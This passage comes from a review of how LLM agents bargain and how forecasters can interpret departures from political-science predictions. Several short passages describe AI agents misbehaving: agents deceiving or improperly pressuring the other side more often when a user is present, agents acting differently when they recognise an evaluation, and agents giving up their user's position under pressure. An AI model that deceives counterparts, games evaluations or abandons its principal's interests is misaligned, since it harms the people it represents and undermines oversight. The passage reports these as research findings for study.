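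That second comparison matters for inferring goals because a model that doesn't allow for mistakes treats every mistake as a preference. The fitted values also usually predicted choices in another game, without refitting, at least as accurately as a perfect planner with the instructed preferences did. An outsider might therefore be able to forecast an agent's choices by watching it play, even without access to its mandate. However, the agents faced a single scripted partner whose rule they knew, which is much simpler than bargaining with nine others.

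Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, studied a task closer to bargaining over a scale. Pairs of Llama-3.3-70B agents each chose one of nine locations. Higher locations brought larger rewards and a greater risk of loss, and each pair received the result for the midpoint of its two choices. The researchers fitted three models to each of 800 agents. The model that gives some weight to the partner's outcome fitted best for 53 percent of agents, compared with 68 percent of people in the same task. The average weight was 0.21 for agents and 0.34 for people.

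Pairs of agents moved towards each other, as people do, but not in the same way. People adjusted more when they were further from their partner and responded to the partner's last move, while the agents responded only weakly to the distance and not detectably to that move. The expected-utility model predicts who will move towards whom in each round. The experimenter should score those predictions as well as the predicted settlement, because a model could get the settlement right and nearly every move wrong.

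Simple baselines are hard to beat here too. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that each LLM's past rate of bluffing predicted its new choices as well as, or better than, every equilibrium and quantal response model they tried. That rate can depend on the prompt as well as the LLM. GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8 percent of the time when the prompt described the game as a story, and 65 to 67 percent when the description was formal or bare. Claude Haiku bluffed 58 or 59 percent of the time with every prompt.

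Other researchers estimate how many steps ahead an LLM reasons about its opponent. *LLM Strategic Reasoning* (2025) combines such steps with quantal response. In *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) fitted a similar model to four LLMs in 144 two-player games. GPT-OSS's choices matched about two steps of reasoning, while those of the other three LLMs and of people matched about one. But Ferraz and colleagues caution that the number of steps describes the choices and not the process behind them. Two versions of Qwen2.5 made almost identical choices, but after the researchers controlled for the payoffs themselves, an internal signal of the payoffs helped predict the choices of only one version.

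### Overfitting and remembered outcomes

A model with enough free settings can match any result. For example, the reconstruction by Scholz and colleagues never converges on one figure, so an analyst who saw the invented average of 7.5 years could stop at round six, where the median is 7.4, and report an error of 0.10 years, slightly less than the weighted mean's 0.11. An analyst who had committed to one round would have missed by 0.9 years.

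Testing the model on new cases exposes this, provided the cases really are new. Abels and colleagues divided their scenarios into four groups, fitted the model on three, tested it on the fourth, and then rotated the groups. They kept all runs of a scenario in the same group. If twenty runs of the emissions case were used for fitting and ten for testing, the model could do well on those ten just by reproducing the results of the first twenty.

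For a fair comparison, if Q is fitted for the expected-utility model, k should be fitted for the weighted mean. Both models should also outperform a baseline that always predicts the point on the scale where the agents usually settle, whoever the parties are. In the invented example, that point is 58 percent of the way up.

If the agents remember that the emissions dispute ended at 8.83, drifting towards that number would also bring them closer to the published forecast of 8.35 and improve its score. It is safer to fit the models on computer-generated cases, which have no real outcome to remember, and keep the historical cases for a final test.

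Even then, the experimenter can check for memory by reversing the scale. The states that wanted 4 years now want 10, those that wanted 10 now want 4, and nothing else changes. If only the inputs matter, an average of 7.5 years in the original should become 6.5 in the mirrored version. If the mirrored runs average 6.9 instead, something is probably raising both averages by about 0.2 years. The cause could be a remembered outcome or a general tendency to favour longer delays. If the increase appears only when the agents are told the real countries and issue, memory is the likelier explanation.

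## How LLM negotiators depart from the predictions

The political models assume that parties reach a settlement, vote against losses, propose what others will accept, and concede more when they are weaker. No experiment has tested all these assumptions together on LLM agents, but several have tested one or two. Most of the LLMs in these studies were at least about a year old by December 2026, and some of the departures from these assumptions are already rarer in newer LLMs.

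### Talks that never reach agreement

Andric (2026), in *Diversity Without Fidelity*, simulated three disputes over regulation, two about limits on banks' trading and one about whose electricity to cut in an emergency. A regulator and four interested parties took fifteen turns in total. On each turn, one agent chose to support, oppose, concede, counter or exit, and gave a short explanation. The regulator would decide anything left unresolved. A program classified the talks as a compromise if concessions made up at least 30 percent of the last ten turns and came from at least two agents, or as a consensus if the agents closed with nearly unanimous support.

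The LLMs were GPT-4.1 from April 2025, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 from late 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from early 2026. Of the 315 main runs in which agents kept no notes, 314 ended without agreement. Andric switched on the LLMs' built-in reasoning in 135 of those runs, none of which reached agreement. GPT-5.2 with reasoning made a counterproposal on every one of its 675 turns. In the electricity dispute, by contrast, DeepSeek agents with reasoning softened their positions in 14 of 15 runs, and no two runs followed the same path, but none of the runs ended in a deal.

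Most runs ended in agreement once each agent kept private notes under five headings: its own concessions, the others' concessions, the state of the talks, its view of its opponents, and the open issues. The agents agreed in 141 of 180 runs, including 84 of 90 for Gemini and DeepSeek combined and 25 of 45 for GPT-5.2. For the notes to help, the agents had to write them themselves. When Andric gave Gemini a ready-made summary of which agents had softened their positions and how many turns remained, all fifteen runs ended without agreement. Free-form private notes didn't help Gemini either.

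The expected-utility model can't predict a number here because the issues have no scale. It does assume that agents drift towards the likely winner, but GPT-5.2's agents with reasoning never moved.

The LLM agents may have been right to hold their positions, since the regulator would settle the open issues without penalizing anyone. Andric gives three reasons to doubt this. First, scripted agents that conceded more often as time ran out reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs under the same rules. Second, agents that were rationally holding out should have produced monotonous talks, but DeepSeek's agents kept exploring. Third, the same LLMs reached agreement when they kept notes.

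None of these replies settles the question. The scripted agents agreed because their program made them concede, and the scenarios have no payoffs to show whether conceding benefited them. Scripts that never conceded, or that mostly waited for another agent to soften its position first, reached no deals. DeepSeek's agents could explore freely as long as they didn't commit. The notes changed what the agents did, even when Andric removed the word "concessions" from the headings, but this doesn't show that the agents were better off.

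The agents have a reason to hold out because, under the prompt, the authority will decide unresolved issues "based on positions taken". Suppose two of the budget agents stand at 20 and 80, and a manager will split the difference at 50 if they fail to agree. If the agent at 80 has already come down to 60, the result is 40, ten points worse for that agent than if it had not moved. Economists who study wage arbitration call this reluctance to concede the chilling effect.

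A forecasting model that includes the fallback could therefore accommodate Andric's results. If every agent expects about as much from the regulator as from a deal, the Nash bargaining solution has almost no gains to divide. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, by contrast, both sides get nothing without a deal, and nearly all the talks succeeded. The two studies differ in many other ways, so finding out how much the fallback matters would require varying it within one game.

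### Voting against losses

In the final experiment of *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, three copies of Qwen3-Next-80B, an LLM from September 2025, voted on 120 offers under a unanimity rule. They voted exactly as a strategic model predicts. They passed all 37 offers that benefited every group. Each of the other 83 would have reduced one group's points, and that group's representative vetoed it.

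These voters had an easy task, because the program showed each of them its payoffs from the offer and the fallback side by side. The task was harder in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), where five parties negotiated five issues and a deal needed four of the five votes. To judge an offer, a party had to add up its private scores on all five issues and compare the total with its fallback. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in agreement and the percentage in which a party accepted less than its fallback.

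| LLM | Reasoning | Agreement | Below a party's fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | On | 94.5 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On | 47.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | On | 95.5 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Off | 99.5 | 67.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | On | 41.5 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Off | 66.5 | 45.9 |

GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning has an almost perfect agreement rate in the table, mostly because it accepted deals it should have refused. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found a similar divide among nine LLMs released between 2024 and the end of 2025. At least one side accepted a loss in 36.2 percent of negotiations with GPT-4o mini and 20.0 percent with Qwen2.5-14B, the only two that didn't reason before answering. Neither side accepted a loss in any negotiation with the three strongest LLMs. In 109 of 138 deals that involved a loss, the buyer had overestimated its revenue.

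Whether an LLM agent votes against an option that would lose it points seems to depend mainly on whether it does the arithmetic. In the ten-state game, the program could print on the ballot each agent's points under both options. The votes would then be a better measure of the agents' preferences, because they would depend less on the agents' ability to multiply.

### Proposers and the votes they need

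LLM proposers are much less reliable than LLM voters. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, one representative publicly requests a plan before another makes the only offer. These are the payoffs in a game where the proposer ignored the request:

| Plan | Proposer | Requester | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Proposer's offer | 77 | 33 | 71 |
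| Other compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

A strategic proposer first works out how the others would vote on each plan. The plan that gives the proposer 77 would give the requester only 33. The requester would get 42 from the fallback, so it would vote no, leaving the proposer with 41. Both compromises are better than the fallback for everyone, so the proposer should offer the one that gives it more, which is 57.

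Qwen3-Next offered the plan worth 77 to itself, but the requester vetoed it and Qwen3-Next received 41. The offer made sense only if the requester was more than 44 percent likely to vote against its own interest, because the break-even payoff was about 57 (0.44 × 77 + 0.56 × 41). Requesters never voted against their own interest in the 83 votes of this kind.

The political models do no better on this game. With equal weights, the pairwise votes of the expected-utility model pick the plan worth 77 to the proposer. It beats the requested plan, for example, because the proposer and the third party gain 26 and 11 points while the requester loses 25. The Nash bargaining solution picks the requested plan, whose product of gains is 10 × 16 × 18 = 2,880, compared with 16 × 5 × 8 = 640 for the other compromise. No method predicted the actual result, which was the fallback. The pairwise votes did predict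 the offer made by the proposer, who behaved as if two votes out of three were enough.

Over 60 games of this type, a strategic proposer would have offered the compromise that favoured itself every time. Qwen3-Next did so twice and chose the requested plan four times. Those six offers passed and the other 54 failed. When the researcher also showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, agreements rose from 6 to 31 of 60. However, picking one of the four plans at random would have produced an offer that benefited everyone about half the time. In those 31 successful games, the proposer chose the compromise that was better for itself only 14 times. It may have just looked for a plan marked as benefiting three groups.

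The voting rule determines how much this weakness matters. GPT-4.1 played 12 games with conflicting interests, each twice under majority rule and twice under unanimity. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, all at one group's expense, while only two passed under unanimity. A proposer that ignores one party can still win a majority, so the problem should be smaller in the ten-state game than in a game where everyone has a veto.

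In other games, LLMs ask for too little. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* gave three players ten chips of each colour and nine turns to trade them. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player had private values between 10 cents and a dollar for the other colours. Each turn, one player proposed a swap, and either of the others could accept it. The players were 216 people, two LLMs from 2024 (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and programs called Bayesian agents. Each kind of player competed in separate groups, with the same chips and values.

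A Bayesian agent is close to the theory's strategic bargainer. It estimates the other players' values from the trades they accept and refuse, then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain. The table shows the percentage of the largest possible total gain that each kind of player achieved.

| Colours of chips | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Bayesian agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 69 | 42 | 74 |
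| 3 | 59 | 62 | 42 | 80 |
| 4 | 54 | 54 | 37 | 73 |

The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered and were often refused, but they gained the most. In games with two chip colours, their lead over people could be due to chance. The LLMs sometimes gave up to five chips for one, and some of their proposals would have left them worse off. People mostly offered about as many chips as they asked for.

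LLMs also settle early when they buy from suppliers. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) measured how much of the bargaining range 18 LLMs kept. Accepting the supplier's first quote would have scored 0.50. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.811, and none got the price down to the supplier's cost. Of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers, 73 ended without a deal. The supplier walked away in only one of those, so the buyers could probably have pushed much harder.

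The proposer that asked for 77 when the requester was certain to refuse and the one that gave five chips for one both failed to weigh what they would gain against the chance of acceptance. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found a similar shortcut among sellers who didn't know whether the buyer faced an average demand of 80 units or 40. In equilibrium, a seller makes an opening offer that only a high-demand buyer accepts, so it can infer from a refusal that demand is low. The LLM sellers instead opened at 60.5 units on average, almost exactly halfway between 40 and 80.

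Some of the newest LLMs in these experiments still misjudge what others will accept. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested ten LLMs, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. In one game, three buyers and three sellers each named a price at the same time. A program matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next pair, and stopped when a bid was too low. When the agents knew only how everyone's values ranked, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6 percent of the possible gains and Grok 4.7 achieved 97.4 percent. When they knew the exact values, these figures fell to 64.1 and 62.1 percent, because the agents demanded more and missed some profitable trades.

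This is weaker evidence of poor strategy than the vetoes are. If a buyer values something at 80 and it costs the seller 40, any price in between could be an equilibrium. A bid of 50 and an asking price of 70 are both reasonable, but together they produce no trade, and neither side can make a second offer.

### How the gains are divided

When two sides bargain without coercion, bargaining theory often measures a side's strength by its patience. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, each side had a discount factor, which sets how quickly a deal loses value. With a factor of 0.9, a deal worth 100 now is worth 90 one round later.

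If both sides know everything and there is no final round, the side that makes the first offer should receive

share = (1 − other side's factor) ÷ (1 − product of both factors)

A buyer with a discount factor of 0.4 who opens against a seller with 0.9 should get 0.1 ÷ 0.64, or 16 percent. The study's benchmark also accounts for the buyer's private knowledge of demand and for who moves first, and it gives this buyer about 13 percent on average. LLM buyers got 40.2 percent. When the buyer had the factor of 0.9 and the seller had 0.4, the benchmark was 91 percent and LLM buyers got 70.9 percent.

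The LLMs therefore responded in the right direction but too weakly. Between these two conditions, the actual share rises by 31 points, about 40 percent of the predicted 78. A forecaster could correct for this by moving the model's predictions towards a more even division. They would have to use pilot runs to estimate how far, because two conditions of a two-party game are weak evidence of how ten agents will divide anything.

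Much besides patience affects the division. The experimental conditions explained only 15 percent of the variation in buyers' shares, and patience accounted for 90 percent of that explained portion. Shares also differed greatly depending on which company made the LLM. When an LLM bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer's average share was 70 percent for Alibaba's Qwen models, 50 percent for Google's Gemini models and 40 percent for OpenAI's models.

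A forecaster might be able to capture such differences in the influence score when the agents come from one company. GPT-5.2 got a larger share than the weaker GPT-5 mini when they bargained with each other, whichever of them was buying. This is harder across companies. Qwen3-Max kept 91.4 percent as a buyer against its own copy but only 61.2 percent against Gemini 3 Pro. The higher share came partly from facing a weak seller, since Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3 percent on average when it sold to other companies' LLMs. If the agents come from different companies, the forecaster has to measure their bargaining strength against each other.

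People, like LLMs, tend towards even shares. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) had people divide a sum in groups of three under majority rule. If everyone knows in advance who will propose in each round, the first proposer can in theory keep everything, because one of the others expects nothing from the next round and will accept nothing now. In the laboratory, the first proposer's share didn't depend on whether the order was predictable, and the divisions became more equal as the game became more complex. A model that overestimates how far LLM agents will exploit each other may also overestimate how far people will.

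An even split can also be wasteful. In Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, two agents bargained over two issues. Each valued one issue twice as much as the other, and they favored different issues, so splitting both equally captured only 75 percent of the best joint value. Two small Llama models averaged between 75 and 84 percent when they reached agreement, though larger LLMs might do better.

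The newest LLMs don't all lean towards equality. Erdogan and colleagues also had a buyer and a seller bargain over one item, with at most six messages. They scored each deal by

4 × buyer's gain × seller's gain ÷ (total gain)²

which is 1 for an even split and 0 if one side gets everything or the talks fail. If the buyer's value is 80 and the seller's cost is 40, a price of 60 scores 1 and a price of 70 scores 0.75. When the agents learned each other's exact values, instead of just whether a profitable price existed, GPT-6 Sol's average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 and Grok 4.7's fell from 0.71 to 0.17. A deal that gave one side about 96 percent of the gain would score 0.17.

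Standard theory predicts a score near 0. The sixth message can only be an acceptance or a rejection, so the agent that starts also makes the last offer and can demand almost everything. Grok 4.7's score was therefore much closer to the theory than GPT-6 Sol's. Grok 4.7 may not have bargained as the theory predicts, because failed talks also lower the average and the score doesn't show which side benefited. Still, a forecaster who assumed that all LLMs split gains evenly would have been right about GPT-6 Sol but badly wrong about Grok 4.7.

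Threats matter more than patience in Bueno de Mesquita's models, but there is much less evidence about how LLMs respond to threats. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes one case in which Claude Opus 5.5 had to divide camping supplies with another group and maximize the two groups' combined score. When the other group's leader threatened to walk away, Opus gave up its proposal, worth 39 points, and accepted the leader's, worth 37. The leader would have taken the 39-point split if Opus had repeated it.

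Opus may not have backed down too easily, because it had no way to tell that the threat was empty. Its message suggests that a walkout would have left each group with 5 points. In that case, insisting on 39 was worth the risk only if Opus estimated the chance that the leader would give in at more than 93 percent. To test whether LLM agents yield too readily, an experimenter could tell them how likely the threat is to be carried out and check whether they still yield when resisting would earn them more points on average.

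### Knowing what the other side wants

The expected-utility model assumes that each party can work out its prospects against every other party and act on the result. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, separated these two abilities. A buyer and a seller negotiated ten terms of a car purchase, such as price, colour, warranty and delivery date. Each had private weights for the terms. The researchers gave a ranked list of the other side's priorities to the buyer, the seller, both or neither, and ran 100 negotiations for each arrangement. The agents were copies of Qwen3-235B (April 2025), and the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025).

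Unless the buyer knows about the list and reacts to it, a strategic seller should do no worse with the list, because the seller can ignore it. In the experiment, giving the seller the list helped the buyer. On a scale where 0 is the walk-away point and 1 is the ideal deal, the buyer's average rose by 0.069, from 0.650, and the seller's fell by 0.044, from 0.446. Going by the reported standard errors, the buyer's gain is unlikely to be chance, but the seller's loss could be. The share of talks that failed also rose, from 13 to 22 percent.

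The informed agents had understood the list, since they identified the other side's main priorities early and mostly correctly in their written reasoning. But when they made concessions, they usually got little or nothing in return on their own priorities. The researchers then required each agent to state what it would give and what it wanted back before every offer. The deals became no more efficient, and the failure rate among informed agents rose from 13 to 20 percent.

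In 123 deals for a sedan in this experiment, the final price followed the first price that either agent proposed much more closely than the weight that either agent put on price. This is a good reason to keep using opening positions, as political forecasters already do, when predicting how LLM agents bargain. It is also evidence against using salience as an input, since a party that cares more about price should get closer to the price it wants. However, the opening prices weren't randomly assigned, so another feature of the negotiation may have affected both the first and final prices.

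Some newer LLMs do use information to their own advantage. In another of Erdogan and colleagues' games, two agents traded goods that they valued differently. When GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 learned the other side's exact values instead of only how it ranked the goods, they made more counteroffers that increased their own gain while reducing the total gain. GPT-6 Sol's total fell from 97.7 to 90.8 percent of the maximum, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 72.1 to 85.6 percent. The car and trading games are too different to show that newer LLMs are generally better at exploiting what they know. But every agent in the ten-state game sees all the positions and stakes, so the results could vary considerably with the choice of LLM.

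### Which assumptions a forecaster can keep

The departures that recur in these experiments affect some parts of a political forecast much more than others.

| Assumption | What LLM agents do | What the forecaster can do |
|---|---|---|
| Parties vote against losses | They usually do if they reason or see the payoffs side by side | Keep the assumption, and measure how often each LLM votes wrongly |
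| Opening positions shape the result | The first price strongly predicted the final one | Keep opening positions, and record who spoke first |
| Proposers anticipate the votes | They often ask for too much or too little | Use the offers that agents make in pilot runs |
| The stronger side gets more | It does, but often by less than theory predicts | Shrink forecasts towards an even division if pilot runs support it |
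| Parties that care more get more | Price weights had little effect on the price of a car | Compare forecasts with and without salience |
| Parties profit from knowing their rivals | Some LLMs do, and others accommodate the rival | Measure each LLM separately |
| Talks produce a settlement | They may not if the fallback is attractive | Include the fallback in the model |

A forecaster could use the model to predict votes from payoffs, which it does reliably, and use pilot runs to predict offers, which the model predicts poorly. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* contains the numbers for a rough test of this approach. Before the 60 games described above, Qwen3-Next had played 60 others with the same structure. It reached 1 agreement when the proposer had only the standard instructions, and 37 when the proposer also saw how many groups would gain from each plan.

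Those rates predict that the later games would reach agreement 2 percent of the time without the counts and 62 percent of the time with them. They actually reached agreement 10 and 52 percent of the time. A model whose proposers anticipate the votes predicts 100 percent in both cases, so the earlier games are a far better guide, even though the instructions weren't identical. In the later games, both versions of the prompt reminded the proposer that it needed three votes.

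Pilot data go out of date whenever someone edits the prompt. Showing the proposer four extra numbers, which it could have calculated from the payoffs it already had, raised the agreement rate from 10 to 52 percent. A political model would have made the same forecast for both prompts, because the payoffs and the voting rule did not change.

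## What a failed forecast says about an agent's goals

An operator whose agents settle far from the forecast can't conclude from the miss alone that they are pursuing something other than their mandates. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, adding four numbers to the prompt raised the agreement rate while the proposer's mandate stayed the same, so the earlier low rate was not evidence of a hidden wish to avoid agreement.

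A miss has at least seven possible causes, and more than one can be at work in the same talks.

| Explanation | What the runs would show | Test that separates it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong inputs | Forecasting models that share the inputs miss in the same direction | Measure the inputs again and recompute |
| Wrong model of bargaining | Even players that only maximize points miss the forecast | Replace every agent with a script that plays for points |
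| Limited skill | The agent earns less than it could, and does better when a program does the arithmetic | Replace its opponent with a script whose replies are known |
| Effect of the protocol | The settlement changes with the turn order, notes or display, although the mandates don't | Replay a fixed history and change one rule |
| Goal beyond the mandate | The agent knowingly gives up points, whichever role it plays | Swap roles, raise the stakes or remove the mandate |
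| Recognition of a test | The agent behaves differently when the prompt hints at an evaluation | Add and remove the hints |
| Copies behaving alike | Agents built on one LLM agree faster, or on a more predictable figure, than mixed groups | Mix model families |

### Causes that don't involve the agent's goals

The inputs may be wrong because the team's written mandate doesn't match what the team wants. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) distinguishes three reasons why an agent may choose differently from its user: their preferences differ, the agent makes technical errors, or the user can't put the preferences into words. It treats the last as the main problem in its own tasks, which involve choices under risk, and finds that information about the user's past choices can help. If the product team would happily accept 45 percent but wrote "no more than 30", an agent that holds out for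 30 is following its mandate. A forecaster who entered the team's real wishes would mistake the badly written instruction for stubbornness in the agent.

The experimenter can check the bargaining model by replacing all ten agents in the emissions game with programs that play only for points. If the programs also settle at 84 months when the expected-utility model forecast 119, the model is wrong about the game, and the LLM agents' goals aren't needed to explain the failed forecast.

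The protocol can have a large effect. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) had agents play seven two-party games with and without a user to consult. The user, played by another LLM, advised one agent and had to approve the final deal. Without a user, the agent read the same preferences in its prompt. Across 11,200 runs with eight LLMs, agents with a user earned 13.7 percent more on average, and 25.9 percent more when they were splitting $100. A forecast based only on the preferences would have been the same for both versions.

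The gain came from the user's advice. It disappeared when the user sent only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you", and it was 7.0 percent when the user gave real advice only before the talks began. But the share of agents that misinformed or improperly pressured the other side roughly doubled when a user was present, even when the replies were stock ones. So an experimenter who tests agents alone may misjudge how agents with users will behave.

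Replaying a finished discussion removes most other differences between two versions of a negotiation. In an earlier stage of the veto study, the researcher took 36 finished discussions and asked GPT-4.1 for new final offers. In some replays, the researcher added to the prompt a count of who would gain from each plan, a reminder of how many votes the offer needed, and an instruction to assume that voters support gains and oppose losses. These additions raised the share of offers that were the proposer's best passable plan by 31.9 percentage points. In the 12 discussions that combined conflicting interests with a unanimity rule, GPT-4.1 proposed one compromise under the standard instructions and nine with the additions.

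Everything before the final offer was the same, so the help must have made the difference. This suggests that the proposer failed to anticipate the votes rather than pursued some other goal. But the help also supplied part of the strategy, and none of the replayed offers went to a vote.

Copies of one LLM can also settle on a figure because they share a default, and an observer may mistake this for compromise. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open-weight LLMs about air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Each LLM's answers were stable across repeated questions, but the LLMs disagreed widely with each other, and the choice of LLM affected the answers more than the wording of the prompt did. If ten copies in the emissions game all default to 84 months, they will converge on it regardless of their votes and stakes. Running the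 game with a mix of LLMs would reveal such a shared default, provided the experimenter rotates the LLMs through the roles to separate an LLM's skill from a state's influence.

### An agent that concedes more than forecast

Suppose the research and product agents bargain alone over the training share, with LLM A playing research and LLM B playing product. Research earns one point for each percentage point above 20, product earns one for each percentage point below 80, and both get nothing without a deal. The Nash bargaining solution is 50. Over many runs the settlement averages 41, so research has conceded nine points more than forecast. (All the results in this example are invented.)

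The experimenter swaps the roles, and the settlement now averages 57. If the research role were just weaker than the forecaster thought, the average would have stayed near 41. The two results average 49, so factors tied to the roles account for one point of the forecast's error. Half the difference between the results is eight points, which is how much A loses to B in either role. This calculation assumes that the two effects are additive.

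Role swaps are necessary even when both agents are copies of one LLM. In the car negotiations that Cosentino and colleagues ran, sellers moved their offers towards what they believed the buyers wanted, while buyers moved theirs away from what they believed the sellers wanted. An experimenter who studied only the sellers might have concluded that the LLM likes to accommodate people.

The swap doesn't show why A loses eight points. A may bargain badly, it may value agreement for its own sake, or it may care how the other side does. To tell these apart, the experimenter has A play the research side against scripted opponents, tells it the rule each opponent follows, and shows it both sides' points for every outcome. Wrong beliefs and bad arithmetic are then unlikely to explain its choices.

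| Script | If A bargains badly | If A values agreement itself | If A cares about the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts any figure that A names | A names 80 | A names 80 | A names less than 80 |
| Offers a deal that is worse for both sides than no deal | A refuses | A accepts | A refuses |

In the bad-deal script, the experimenter sets the fallbacks at 20 points for research and 50 for product, and the scripted offer is 35 percent. Research would get 15 points and product 45, each five below its fallback. If A accepts, agreement itself is apparently worth more than five points to it. The experimenter can find out how much more by gradually worsening the deal.

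If A names 80 and refuses the bad deal, weak bargaining is the more likely reason it loses eight points to B. Giving A more help during the real talks, such as a running estimate of what B will accept, would test this further, because a weak bargainer should then lose less.

Caution could also explain the concessions. Suppose both fallbacks are 0 again, and a script always accepts 50 percent but accepts 65 percent only four times in five. Naming 50 earns research 30 points, and naming 65 earns 0.8 × 45 = 36 on average. An agent that names 50 may dislike risk, or it may value agreement itself at more than 30 points, the value at which the two choices tie (30 + 30 = 0.8 × (45 + 30)).

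Raising the stakes can distinguish these two explanations. If every payoff is ten times as large, agreement must be worth more than 300 points to justify the safe choice, so an agent that values it at 40 points should switch to 65. An agent whose caution follows the power formula used earlier for lotteries makes the same choice at both stakes. The test fails if the agent values agreement more when the stakes are higher, because it will then look cautious.

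A may also be responding to what its opponent says rather than to the offers. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) describes another benchmark, TERMS-Bench, in which a program chooses the opponent's offers and a fixed LLM puts them into words. This setup lets an experimenter change the tone while keeping the offers the same. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) uses "capitulation" to mean giving up a user's stated position because of an ultimatum, false urgency or repetition. If A refuses 35 percent when the message is plain but accepts it when the opponent demands an answer within two minutes, and the game has no such deadline, then the pressure changed A's decision.

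### Default preferences in delegated bargaining

Developers train chatbots to be honest and helpful to whoever is talking to them, which in a negotiation includes the other side. *Loyal Agents* (2026) gives the example of a seller who asks how flexible the buyer is on price. A candid answer from the buyer's agent helps the seller make an offer and weakens the buyer's position. An outsider who saw the agent concede might infer that it wants to please the seller, when it may simply have answered a question.

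Evidence of a preference for fairness comes mostly from simple games. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) studied Google's Gemma in the ultimatum game with a standard model of fairness. In that model, a player's utility is its money minus either α times the amount by which it is behind the other player or β times the amount by which it is ahead. Gemma's estimated β was 0.542. When a player that already has half the money keeps one more dollar, the gap grows by two dollars, which lowers its utility by 2 × 0.542 = 1.08. That is more than the 1 it gains from the dollar, so a proposer with this β splits the money evenly.

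The other estimate shows that a fitted number may describe behaviour poorly. Gemma accepted any positive offer, but the study estimated its α at 0.454. In the usual form of the model, a player with that α refuses any offer below about 24 percent of the money. Either the study used a different form or the estimate doesn't describe what Gemma did.

In the dictator game, the other player has to accept any offer, so fear of refusal can't be a motive for a generous one. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) cites early experiments in which ChatGPT 3.5 tended towards fairness in this game too, but it warns that LLMs' responses can depend on a prompt's wording and even its punctuation. It therefore tests many recent LLMs with neutral variations of the same prompt.

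An agent's behavior without a mandate depends on the task, as Abels and colleagues found when they compared questionnaires with games, so removing the mandate doesn't directly reveal the agent's default preferences. If the agents in the budget meeting keep settling at 50 without any mandates, they may prefer even splits, or they may be picking the obvious number because nothing is at stake. The experimenter can check by moving the ends of the scale. If the choices run from 20 to 100 and the agents now settle at 60, they are choosing the midpoint.

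Users may not notice when an agent's defaults or weaknesses cost them money. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* cites Anthropic field pilots in which LLM agents traded on behalf of employees. The quality of the LLM affected the prices, but the employees didn't notice the difference. Operators who rely on user complaints could therefore be slow to discover these problems.

### Why behaviour alone can't identify a goal

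Even a complete record of what an agent does isn't enough to identify its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function R, which scores outcomes, and a planner p, which turns those scores into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) explains the agent if p(R) = π, where π is the agent's behaviour in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows π completely, so watching the agent for longer can't help.

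Suppose the research agent always votes for the higher of two training shares. All four of these pairs produce its votes:

| Goal | Decision rule |
|---|---|
| A high training share | Choose the option that is best for the goal |
| A low training share | Choose the option that is worst for the goal |
| None | Vote for the higher figure, whatever the goal |
| To cast exactly these votes | Choose the vote that scores best right now |

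For any observed behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour, such as one that ignores the reward function altogether. Armstrong and Mindermann also define −p as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R, so −p with the reward −R behaves exactly like p with R.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, using the length of the shortest computer program as their measure of simplicity. A program that describes the agent's behaviour needs only a few more lines to become a pair of planner and goal in which the agent has no goal, or one in which its goal is to do exactly what it does. A realistic account of a person is longer because it also has to specify which actions were mistakes and how bad they were. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so we can't use simplicity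 to distinguish a goal from its opposite.

The claim that realistic accounts are longer is a conjecture, supported by evidence about the complexity of human biases. An LLM agent with a one-sentence mandate and few lapses might have a short description. The result about opposites doesn't depend on that conjecture, but it does require a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the realistic account is a single character.

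This ambiguity doesn't make the agent harder to forecast, because all four pairs predict the same votes. It matters when an operator changes the planner, for instance by giving the same mandate to a more capable LLM. If A loses the eight points because it bargains badly, a better bargainer should lose fewer. If the underlying model prefers to reach agreement and the new one does too, the operator may pay for the upgrade and still lose the eight points.

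### Assumptions, interventions and interpretability

People judge each other's aims all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions that didn't come from observation. The two researchers call these normative assumptions and think a few minimal ones might be enough to infer the rest from data.

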